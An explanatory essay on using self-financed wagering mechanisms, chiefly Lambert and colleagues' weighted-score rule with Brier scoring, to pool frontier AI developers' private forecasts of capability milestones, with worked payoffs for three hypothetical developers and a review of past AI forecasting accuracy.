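# Wagering mechanisms for pooling AI developers' private capability forecasts

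## What AI developers know in advance, and how a forecast is scored

A wagering mechanism combines several parties' forecasts of the same event. Each party submits a probability and stakes money on it. Once the outcome is known, an operator divides the money according to how accurate each probability was, so that well-informed forecasters gain at the expense of badly informed ones. It might suit frontier AI developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable AI models.

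AI developers learn about coming capabilities before anyone else because they watch training runs in progress, test models before release and keep some models for internal use. This evidence bears on when AI will reach a given level of performance, which governments and the public would also like to know, but the companies have commercial reasons to keep the evidence private. A probability reveals much less than a training log, so a developer might share its forecast without sharing its logs if it had a reason to state the probability honestly.

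An investigation in autumn 2026 gives some idea of the private evidence AI developers hold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic shared training metrics, computing figures, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

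The internal data also changed the estimated pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise steady pace. Adding the internal models rules out that reading. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Developers therefore have better evidence than outsiders, but it isn't conclusive. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

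### How well outsiders have forecast AI progress

If outsiders could already predict progress from public information, developers' private evidence would add little. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the most detailed test of this for 2025, a survey by AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Most were fairly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, later compared their median forecasts with the results.

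| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software faults to repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
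| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was about 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench.

Developers' private knowledge explains little of the Cybench miss. From the few dozen written rationales, Epoch AI suspects that some respondents thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the trend, while others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45 percent with OpenAI's o1 model, as Binksmith and colleagues later explained. Of these causes, only the guess about what developers would publish concerns something developers know better than outsiders. Some outsiders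 also did well. AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, noted in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its own staff had outperformed the field on Cybench in particular.

FrontierMath comes closer to showing how much inside knowledge improves a forecast. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on the test, where the previous best was 2 percent. OpenAI knew this before the announcement, but the early respondents did not. Their median forecast was roughly 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 had passed it before 2025 began. Epoch AI found that the median among later respondents was about 10 points too high. The later error was two thirds smaller, but different people answered before and after the announcement, so this was not a controlled experiment. It still suggests that one private test result can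 improve forecasts a lot and can also mislead forecasters.

For revenue, by contrast, respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. The companies knew their current sales exactly, while the survey's baseline used an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Yet Epoch AI estimates that a correct baseline would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion, because most of the surprise came from later growth.

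Progress has already overtaken many forecasts for 2026, though they do not formally settle until 31 December. METR's time horizon, a closely watched measure, is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes at a given success rate. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest horizon at 80 percent success by the end of the year, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the progress that the panel expected by December had arrived within three weeks of the survey's opening.

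AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the same panel predicted (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In January 2026, when the time horizon at 50 percent success was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised to allow for a faster recent pace. By early March, her forecast looked too low. In August, she scored ten more of her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to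 50 percent faster than she had predicted, although an AI that could organise a 100-guest wedding was still a long way off.

Some forecasts were too fast, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that to about 75 percent.

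Pooling forecasts reduces some of these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But a median cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. When nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, adding forecasters with the same public information won't correct the error, but adding someone with different information might.

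None of these records compares developers' private probabilities with outsiders' on the same questions, so it remains unproven whether developers forecast AI capabilities better. The nearest evidence is Todd's finding that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. A listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Those were public statements from people with products to sell and investors to impress, so they are weak evidence of what those people would have said with their own money at risk.

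### Writing a question that a judge can settle

A claim such as "AI will soon do the work of a research mathematician" is too vague to bet on, because two honest people could disagree about whether it had come true even with the same evidence. To turn it into a capability milestone, the organisers have to specify a test, a threshold, a date and a judge. They also have to say which models count, including whether an unreleased model that passes the test does.

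A fairly good example is *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold. The question takes its rules from AI Digest's 2026 survey. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. The answer is the highest accuracy anyone has reported by 31 December 2026, and adding a threshold, say 70 percent, would turn the question into a milestone. A system may not submit many answers and keep the best, and its computing may not cost more than a human's wages for the same work. The judge, Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, may include a model that was released in 2026 but tested later. If Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, issues a revised version of comparable difficulty, that version counts.

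That last clause became useful within months, when Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A precise threshold matters too. By September, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. With loose wording, this could be mistaken for one system scoring 100 percent in one run.

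For wagers in the millions, even this question would need tightening, because it leaves open whether an unreleased model counts. If unreleased models don't count, a developer with a finished model above the threshold can decide the outcome by choosing when to release it. If they do count, someone independent has to test them in confidence. The tester needs to be independent because results differ. OpenAI reported about 25 percent for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score Epoch AI measured was 18.7 percent. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so it would have a conflict of interest if it bet on the score.

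AI Digest's 2025 survey shows what to avoid. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of the year, a model with a "High" risk score for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. The question had a date and a threshold, but OpenAI defined the scale, ran the tests and announced the grades. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework, which left the question without an answer. The same revision affected a related question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous, but Epoch AI's final tally counts it as a yes. Such uncertainty matters little in a survey, but it would lead to a lawsuit if each side had wagered $10 million.

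Good questions may also be getting harder to write. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test that separates strong models from weak ones today may be close to its ceiling by the deadline.

### Scoring a probability

For a question with a clear answer, the operator needs a way to reward accuracy without rewarding exaggeration. The starting point is the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If a ticket pays $100 when AI reaches the milestone and nothing otherwise, its expected payoff is $80 for someone who believes the probability is 0.8. A risk-neutral participant cares only about this average, not about how widely the payoffs vary.

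An obvious scoring rule, one minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, encourages forecasters to exaggerate their confidence. The outcome is coded 1 if AI reaches the milestone and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports *r* expects a score of 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which equals 0.2 + 0.6*r*. This is highest at *r* = 1, so they do best by claiming certainty.

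Squaring the gap cures the problem. The Brier score, in the form used from here on, is one minus the squared gap, so that higher is better. (Many forecasters use the squared gap itself, where lower is better.) With a belief of 0.8, the expected score from reporting *r* is:

0.8 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + 0.2 × [1 − *r*²] = 0.2 + 1.6*r* − *r*² = 0.84 − (*r* − 0.8)²

The 0.84 does not depend on the report. The other term is a penalty of (*r* − 0.8)², which disappears only when the report equals the belief. Some worked values:

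| Report | Score if AI reaches the milestone | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The same algebra works for any belief *p*. Reporting *r* instead of *p* lowers the expected score by (*r* − *p*)². A scoring rule is called proper if, like this one, it gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true belief.

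Changing a proper scoring rule can easily make it improper. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute converted the Brier scores on ForecastBench, its forecasting leaderboard, to a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the rankings stayed the same. Preserving the rankings is enough for a leaderboard but might not be enough for payments. On any single question, the failed rule above ranks forecasts in the same order as the Brier score, yet it rewards a false claim of certainty.

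The penalty for a small misreport is also small. Suppose an operator paid $1 million per point of score. A forecaster who believed 0.8 and reported 0.7 would lose $10,000 on average, so anyone who stood to gain more than that elsewhere from a lower number would report one. The operator could not detect this from one result, because an honest forecast of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

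Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, face the same capability milestone. A believes the probability of AI reaching it in time is 0.8, perhaps because an internal model is already close to the threshold. B believes it is 0.5, and C believes it is 0.3, perhaps after a disappointing, undisclosed training run. Each wagers $10 million, which is the most it can lose. If an operator simply paid each developer in proportion to its Brier score, and the developers cared only about that payment, all three would do best to report what they believe. But the operator would need its own money, because even a poor forecast usually earns a positive score. Wagers can remove that expense by having the less accurate developers pay the more accurate ones.

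## Lambert's wagering mechanism, worked through with three developers

Lambert, Langford and colleagues set out the weighted-score wagering mechanism, a payment rule that needs no outside money, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008). They developed it in a journal version, *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (2014). After the event, the operator compares each participant's score with the wager-weighted average score and moves money from participants below the average to those above it. Luo, Pennock and Wang take this mechanism as their starting point in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), where language models place the wagers.

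### From racetrack betting to scored probabilities

Lambert and colleagues derive the rule from pool betting, the system many racetracks use. Joseph Oller, a Spanish entrepreneur, invented it in 1867, as Freeman and Pennock recount in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (2018). Each bettor puts money on one outcome. Those who picked the wrong outcome lose their wagers, and those who picked the right one split the whole pot in proportion to their wagers.

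The bets fund all the payouts, but a bettor's best choice depends on how others have bet. Suppose developer A thinks the milestone has a probability of 0.8 and has $10 million to bet in a pool where others have put $90 million on success and $10 million on failure. A bet on success would win only $1 million if the milestone were reached and lose $10 million if it were not, an average loss of $1.2 million. A bet on failure would win $45 million with probability 0.2 and lose $10 million with probability 0.8, an average gain of $1 million. A would therefore do best to bet against an event it thinks likely, and anyone who read the bet as a forecast would be misled.

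This flaw hardly matters in a large crowd. Freeman and Pennock simulated a version of pool betting in which software places each bettor's money according to a reported probability. They used real forecasts from an online sports contest, with 64 to 1,574 forecasters per event. Even with very unequal wagers, only about 0.07 percent of participants could have gained by misreporting. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a rule for them has to work with few participants.

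Lambert and colleagues' first repair is to shrink the payments by multiplying every gain and loss by the winners' share, the fraction of the pot bet on the correct outcome. In the pool above, a bet on success would then win or lose $0.91 million, and A would expect to make $0.55 million. A bet on failure would win or lose $8.18 million, and A would expect to lose $4.91 million. After this change, a bettor does best by picking the outcome it thinks more likely, whatever the others do.

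A pick is still a crude forecast, because a bettor who believes 0.6 and a bettor who believes 0.9 make the same one. So Lambert and colleagues let participants report a probability instead. After the rescaling, a bettor's payoff is its wager times the difference between two numbers: 1 or 0, for a right or wrong pick, and the winners' share of the pot. They replace the 1 or 0 with a proper score of the reported probability. The winners' share then turns into the wager-weighted average of everyone's scores, which gives the formula:

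net payoff = wager × (own score − wager-weighted average score)

If participant *i* wagers *wᵢ* and scores *sᵢ*, its net payoff is *wᵢ* × [*sᵢ* − (*w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + … + *wₙsₙ*)/*W*], where *W* is the total of all wagers. Any proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1 works, and the journal version uses the Brier score. Because two scores in that range can't differ by more than 1, no participant can win or lose more than its wager.

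### What A, B and C would win and lose

The illustrative payoffs below come from the formula, assuming each developer reports honestly and wagers $10 million. They are in millions of dollars and may not sum exactly because of rounding.

| | A | B | C | Average or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 (pooled forecast) |
| Score if AI reaches the milestone | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
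| Payoff if AI reaches the milestone | +2.20 | +0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Score if it does not | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Payoff if it does not | −3.13 | +0.77 | +2.37 | 0 |
| Payoff each expects, given its own belief | +1.13 | +0.43 | +0.97 | |

If AI reaches the milestone, A's score of 0.96 is 0.22 above the average of 0.74, so A gains 0.22 times $10 million, or $2.20 million. C scores 0.23 below the average and loses $2.30 million.

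Lambert and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the same payments can be read as separate bets between pairs of developers. In each pair, the developer whose report was further from the outcome pays the other. The payment is the product of their two wagers, divided by the total wagered by all three developers, times the difference between their squared distances from the outcome. Here, the product of the wagers divided by the total is $3.33 million for each pair. If AI reaches the milestone, C pays A $1.50 million and B $0.80 million, while B pays A $0.70 million. If it does not, A pays C $1.83 million and B $1.30 million, while B pays C $0.53 million. B, whose report is between the other two, collects more than it pays in both cases.

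All three developers expect to profit, even though the payments sum to zero, because each calculates its expected payment from its own probability and thinks the others are mistaken. A developer's expected profit is its wager times the wager-weighted average of the squared differences between its report and everyone's reports, including its own. For A, this is $10 million × (0 + 0.09 + 0.25)/3, or $1.13 million. If all three believed 0.5, no money would change hands. Developers that expect to agree with one another therefore have nothing to gain from taking part, even if their shared forecast would be very useful to everyone else.

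The pooled forecast of 0.53 is the average of the three reports, because the wagers are equal. The payment rule doesn't require this method. The operator sees each report separately and could discard an outlier or give more weight to a developer with a good record. Luo and colleagues also describe a geometric average, which pulls the result towards any forecaster who is nearly certain. For these three reports it gives 0.54, so the choice hardly matters.

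The sums at risk are much smaller than the wagers. A's loss of $3.13 million is the largest in the table and less than a third of what A put in. With a report of 0.8, A could lose at most $4.27 million, and only if both rivals had reported 0 and AI missed the milestone. Such limited losses might reassure a finance department, but they also weaken the incentives. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan object in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (2017) that this mechanism and others like it leave much of participants' money unused even when further bets would suit both sides.

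### Earlier ways of sharing the money

If an operator gave the whole pot to the most accurate forecaster, B could not win with an honest report of 0.5, because A would be closer if AI reached the milestone and C would be closer if it did not. B would have to report more than 0.8 or less than 0.3 to win anything. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues describe a real case in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then chosen the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

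Kilgour and Gerchak avoided this problem in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). Under their rule, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The payments sum to zero, and a forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it maximises its expected payment by reporting honestly. At $10 million per point of score, A would gain $3.30 million if AI reached the milestone and lose $4.70 million if it did not. Both figures are one and a half times A's payoffs under the weighted-score mechanism.

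The drawback is that everyone has to accept the same stakes. Suppose A wants to wager $20 million while B and C can afford only $10 million each, and the operator doubles A's payment to match. If AI reaches the milestone, the operator owes A $6.60 million and B $0.15 million but can collect only $3.45 million from C, which leaves it $3.30 million short. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) adapts shared scoring to unequal wagers, but Lambert and colleagues point out that honest reporting is no longer the best strategy under the adapted rule.

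The weighted-score mechanism allows unequal wagers by weighting each score by its wager and including each participant's own score in the average. When A wagers $20 million, A gains $3.30 million if AI reaches the milestone, while B loses $0.45 million and C loses $2.85 million. If AI does not reach it, A loses $4.70 million, B gains $1.55 million and C gains $3.15 million. The payoffs sum to zero in both cases. This flexibility matters because AI developers' budgets differ so much. Equal stakes would either exclude smaller developers or be too small to matter much to the largest.

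Unequal wagers also change the pooled forecast. A's extra $10 million raises it from 0.53 to 0.60, although nobody has learned anything new. The bigger wager is only a weak signal here that A has better information, though in theory it should be a good one. Luo and colleagues note that a risk-neutral participant should wager as much as the operator allows if it expects to beat the average, and nothing if it expects to fall short. A participant whose belief is fixed never expects to fall short, so every developer would wager the maximum. Without a cap, the pooled forecast would then mostly reflect who had the most money. Lambert and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that participants set their wagers in advance, out of a fixed budget. An operator could get a similar result with a common limit, such as $10 million each.

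### Why the honest report pays best

The proof of truthfulness takes two lines. Let *w* be A's wager, and separate A's own score from the average:

A's payoff = *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × A's score − (*w*/*W*) × (sum of each rival's wager times its score)

Expected cost of reporting *d* away from the true belief = *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × *d*²

In the first line, A's report affects only A's score. The number multiplying that score is positive as long as someone else has wagered, and the score is proper, so A maximizes its expected payoff by reporting honestly. The second line follows from the Brier score's squared penalty for misreporting. A doesn't have to guess what B and C will report, as Landgraf had to with his competitors, because their reports appear only in a part of the payoff that A cannot change.

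For A, the multiplier is $10 million × 2/3, or $6.67 million. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs A about $67,000 on average, and reporting 0.5 costs $600,000. These are small penalties for a company that wagers $10 million. If A wagered $20 million, the cost of a 0.1 misreport would rise only to $100,000, and it would stay below $200,000 however much A wagered, because B and C have wagered only $20 million between them. To give A a stronger reason to be honest, the operator would have to persuade B and C to raise their wagers.

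The penalty is especially weak for unlikely events. If A believed a dangerous capability had a probability of one in a thousand but reported one in a hundred, the expected cost would be about $540. A government might care a great deal about the difference between those probabilities. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises such errors much more heavily, but it has no lower limit, so it could not guarantee that no developer loses more than its wager.

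### What the axioms would mean among AI developers

Lambert and colleagues justify the formula by listing properties, or axioms, that a wagering mechanism should have. Their participants are abstract bettors, but each axiom has a practical meaning for competing companies.

**Anonymity** means that payments depend on reports and wagers, not on who submitted them. OpenAI and a ten-person start-up would receive the same payment for the same report and wager. This protects small developers from an operator that favours its largest participants. It also prevents the operator from paying a higher rate to a developer with unusually good evidence, although the operator can still give that developer's report more weight in the pooled forecast.

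**Proportionality.** A participant's expected payoff rises as its own report gets closer to the true probability and falls as any other participant's report gets closer. If the true probability were 0.6, B would gain $0.37 million on average, A would gain $0.07 million and C would lose $0.43 million. This rewards a developer for gathering better evidence, for example by running another test before it reports. It also gives developers a reason, on top of their existing commercial ones, to keep their evidence from rivals until the reports are in. If A showed C its internal results and C raised its report from 0.3 to 0.8, A's expected profit would fall from $1.13 million to $0.30 million.

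**Sybilproofness.** A "sybil" is a false identity, and a sybilproof mechanism gives nobody a reason to create one. Large technology companies could use their subsidiaries this way. Under shared scoring with equal stakes, A could enter twice, once through a subsidiary, reporting 0.8 each time. Its gain if AI reached the milestone would rise from $3.30 million to $4.40 million, and its loss if AI missed would rise from $4.70 million to $6.27 million. Its expected profit would rise by a third, from $1.70 million to $2.27 million. Under the weighted-score mechanism, A's total payoff would stay the same if it divided its $10 million among any number of subsidiaries that all made the same report.

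Sybilproofness doesn't prevent collusion between real companies. Chun and Shachter (2011) found that a group whose members disagree can raise its total payoff by submitting one common report, a result explained in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014). If A and C both reported 0.55, the average of their beliefs, they would together be $0.42 million better off at B's expense, whether or not AI reached the milestone. The pooled forecast would still be 0.53 in this case, but the operator would no longer see that A and C disagree sharply, which may be the most interesting thing about their forecasts.

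**Homogeneity** means that if every developer multiplies its wager by the same number, every payoff is multiplied by that number too. It therefore doesn't matter whether the operator keeps its accounts in dollars or yen, and developers can rehearse with small sums. In a trial where each developer wagered $10,000, A would gain $2,200 if AI reached the milestone. The penalties would also shrink, so a misreport of 0.1 would cost A only $67. Honest behaviour in such a trial would be weak evidence of how developers would behave when they had larger outside interests.

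The mechanism is budget-balanced, meaning that the participants' gains and losses sum to zero in every outcome. A neutral body, such as a university or a charity, could therefore run it without a sponsor or a financial stake in the result. But the developers can't profit as a group, so a developer that doubts it knows better than the others has good reason to stay out. Lambert and colleagues accept that experts who don't enjoy betting will often need a subsidy before they take part.

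### Why no other formula has all five properties

Many other payment rules have some of these properties, but Lambert and colleagues prove that only one formula, up to a scaling factor, has them all. Their theorem covers every budget-balanced rule in which payments vary smoothly with the reports and nobody can lose more than its wager. If such a rule is also anonymous, proportional, sybilproof and homogeneous, each payoff must equal the one given by the formula above, with the Brier score, times a constant between 0 and 1. With a constant of one half, A would gain $1.10 million instead of $2.20 million, and misreporting would cost half as much. Lambert and colleagues choose 1, because any smaller number guarantees that participants get back a fixed share of their wagers however badly they forecast.

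The proof first shows that each payoff is a sum of separate pieces, each of which depends on only one participant's report. Suppose instead that B's report changed the effect of A's report on A's payoff. Proportionality makes the honest report best for A whatever B reports, so when A is honest, this interaction must average to zero across the two outcomes, weighted by A's probability. Proportionality also makes A's payoff lowest when B reports the true probability, so the interaction must also average to zero under B's probability. A quantity with one value for success and one for failure can average to zero under two different probabilities only if both values are zero.

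The next step is to find the form of each piece. Proportionality requires that a closer report always earn more on average, so a report that is 0.1 too high must earn the same on average as one that is 0.1 too low. Lambert and his coauthors show that only the squared gap meets this requirement for every possible probability, which leads to the Brier score. If all participants have wagered the same amount, anonymity gives everyone's pieces the same coefficients. Budget balance requires that whatever one participant loses through a bad report go to the others.

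Sybilproofness extends the result to unequal wagers. A developer that wagers $20 million must receive the same total as two developers that wager $10 million each and submit the same report. Dividing every wager into many small equal ones therefore reduces the general case to the equal-wager case already solved. Homogeneity then keeps the scaling factor the same whatever the size of the pot.

The theorem depends on a strong version of proportionality. Lambert and colleagues show that if a designer requires only that a participant do best, and its rivals do worst, when the participant reports the true probability, then any smooth proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1 can replace the Brier score. The 2008 paper reaches a similar conclusion from slightly different axioms, including truthfulness. The case for the weighted average is therefore stronger than the case for the Brier score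 in particular.

The uniqueness result also implies that no mechanism with the core properties in the 2008 paper can more than double a participant's money, so a designer who wants larger rewards must give up at least one of those properties. At a racetrack, a bettor who correctly backs an outsider can win many times the wager. A developer that privately knows AI is about to reach a milestone, while its two rivals report nearly zero, could win at most $6.67 million on a $10 million wager. Lambert and colleagues offer an alternative without this limit, which divides the pot in proportion to wager times score, but participants can then gain by misreporting. Another variant adjusts the scoring rule to the range of values that other participants consider likely. This makes small differences in accuracy worth more money, but the variant is not sybilproof.

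Their remedy for low stakes has fewer drawbacks in theory. The operator tosses a coin after collecting the reports. On heads it uses the usual score, and on tails it gives a score of 1 to anyone whose forecast was on the right side of one half and 0 to anyone whose forecast was on the wrong side. If the coin came up tails and AI reached the milestone, C would lose $6.67 million instead of $2.30 million. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because a false report never raises a developer's expected score under the cruder rule and lowers it under the usual one.

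These are mathematical results, and Lambert and colleagues left it to later research to find out how people behave when they face the mechanism.

### What the proof assumes

The two-line proof compares A's honest report with other reports while holding everything else fixed, including A's belief, the other developers' reports and the chance of success. It also counts only the money the mechanism pays. Each simplification is an assumption about the participants.

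Lambert and colleagues assume that beliefs are immutable, so A would still believe 0.8 after learning that C had wagered $10 million on 0.3. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the proofs that honesty is best, by Kilgour and Gerchak and by Lambert and colleagues, cover only the case where the other reports are constant, with no connection to one another or to the outcome. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people who trade and bet disagree all the time, and often continue to. The assumption is harder to defend for AI developers, because each knows that the others hold private test results, and a participant that learns from the others may do better with a slightly dishonest report.

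Participants must also be risk-neutral. Lambert and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the sums are small, citing research on racetrack betting. A $10 million wager is small for the largest developers but could be a serious risk for a start-up. A risk-averse company may move its report towards the middle to make its payoffs vary less.

The proof also requires that nobody have an outside stake. If a forecast of 0.9 would impress A's investors, A can report 0.9 at an expected cost of $67,000.

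Finally, the proof requires that no participant control the outcome. It assumes that A's believed probability stays at 0.8 whatever A reports or wagers. But an AI developer can affect the outcome, because it decides how much computing power to spend on a model, when to test it and whether to release it before the deadline.

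## Two redesigns for forecasters who learn from one another

The proof that honesty pays best assumes that developers' beliefs are fixed. If developers learn from one another's wagers, they may refuse to join the weighted-score mechanism, and those that join may have a reason to distort their reports. Two later designs replace the average that the operator compares each score with. Chen and colleagues' version stops participants from making money without risk, and Luo and colleagues' version preserves the incentive to report honestly when beliefs change. The dollar figures for A, B and C below are illustrative calculations from the published formulas.

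### Why rational developers might not bet at all

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem in 1982. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, rational, risk-neutral participants won't make any bet whose gains and losses sum to zero. The theorem applies to people who share a prior, the probability they would give an event before seeing any private evidence. Such people can disagree only because they have seen different evidence, so a rival's willingness to bet against them suggests that the rival has seen something that points the other way.

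Together, the three developers expect to gain $2.53 million from a pool that only moves money between them, so at least one of them must be wrong. If they share a prior, none of them can expect a profit. Each developer joins only if it expects at least to break even, given its own evidence and the fact that the others have joined. Its expected payoff, averaged over all the evidence the developers might have seen, is therefore at least zero. Since the payoffs always sum to zero, each average must be exactly zero, and even a small legal bill is enough to keep everyone out.

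Suppose the shared prior is 0.5 and the three companies' evidence comes from unrelated tests. Bayes' rule would combine their beliefs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 into a probability of 0.63. If each company could work out what the others knew, all three would report 0.63 and no money would change hands.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption of immutable beliefs with an example in which it is plausible. Companies with data on web users bet on whether a particular user will respond to an advertisement, and their software has milliseconds to decide. An AI developer would have weeks to ask why a competitor wanted to take the other side. It might still bet, because companies can be overconfident about their own evidence, but a mechanism that relies on overconfidence will attract the wrong forecasters.

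### Paying developers to take part

Lambert and colleagues assume that bettors who share a prior enjoy betting, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For experts who don't enjoy betting, they propose a subsidy, which an outside sponsor can pay in two ways.

The simpler way is for the sponsor to add a lump sum *M* to the total wagers *W*. The operator divides the larger pot in the same proportions as before, so each developer receives a share of *M* proportional to its wager, plus its ordinary payoff multiplied by 1 + *M*/*W*. With $3 million from the sponsor, each developer gets $1 million plus 1.1 times its ordinary payoff. C would lose $1.53 million instead of $2.30 million if AI reached the milestone. If the true probability were 0.63, C would earn about $0.4 million on average by reporting 0.3, instead of losing about $0.6 million.

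A larger subsidy attracts developers with nothing to contribute. At $13.7 million, all three developers would profit whatever happened, even the one with the worst forecast. Lambert and colleagues note that a small subsidy has the advantage of keeping away uninformed forecasters, who would lose their deposits to informed ones.

Alternatively, the sponsor can join the pool with its own forecast and wager. On average, a developer then gains from the sponsor only if its report is closer to the true probability than the sponsor's. Suppose a government agency wagers $10 million on a report of 0.2. It would lose $2.85 million if AI reached the milestone and gain $2.15 million if not. But if the agency reported 0.5, it would gain $0.08 million in the first case and $0.58 million in the second, so it would take money from the developers it meant to subsidise either way.

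Even a badly informed sponsor may not attract every developer, because developers also bet against one another. Lambert and colleagues note that a forecaster who knows slightly more than the sponsor, but much less than its rivals, may still stay out. The payments between forecasters become negligible only when the sponsor's wager is large compared with all of theirs. If the agency wagered $300 million, the payments between developers would shrink by a factor of 11. Even then, the agency could lose at most $27.3 million, because the developers' small wagers limit their winnings.

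### How changing wagers distort reports

A subsidy can bring developers into the pool, but it may not make them report honestly. In the weighted-score mechanism, A's report affects its payoff through the term −*w*(1 − *w*/*W*)(*r* − *X*)², where *w* is A's wager, *W* is the total wagered, *r* is A's report, and *X* is 1 if AI reaches the milestone and 0 if not. The earlier proof treated *W* as fixed. But A doesn't know *W* when it reports, and a rival may wager more when it has good evidence, so *W* may be related to *X*.

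A's best report makes the expected value of (1 − *w*/*W*)(*r* − *X*) equal to zero. Solving for *r* gives Lambert and colleagues' formula:

best report = true belief − Cov(*w*/*W*, *X*) / (1 − E[*w*/*W*])

Here E is the expected value given A's evidence, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If rivals wager more when success is likely, A's share of the total is smaller in those cases, so the covariance is negative. A then reports too high a number, because it loses more from errors when the total is large and so fits its report to those cases.

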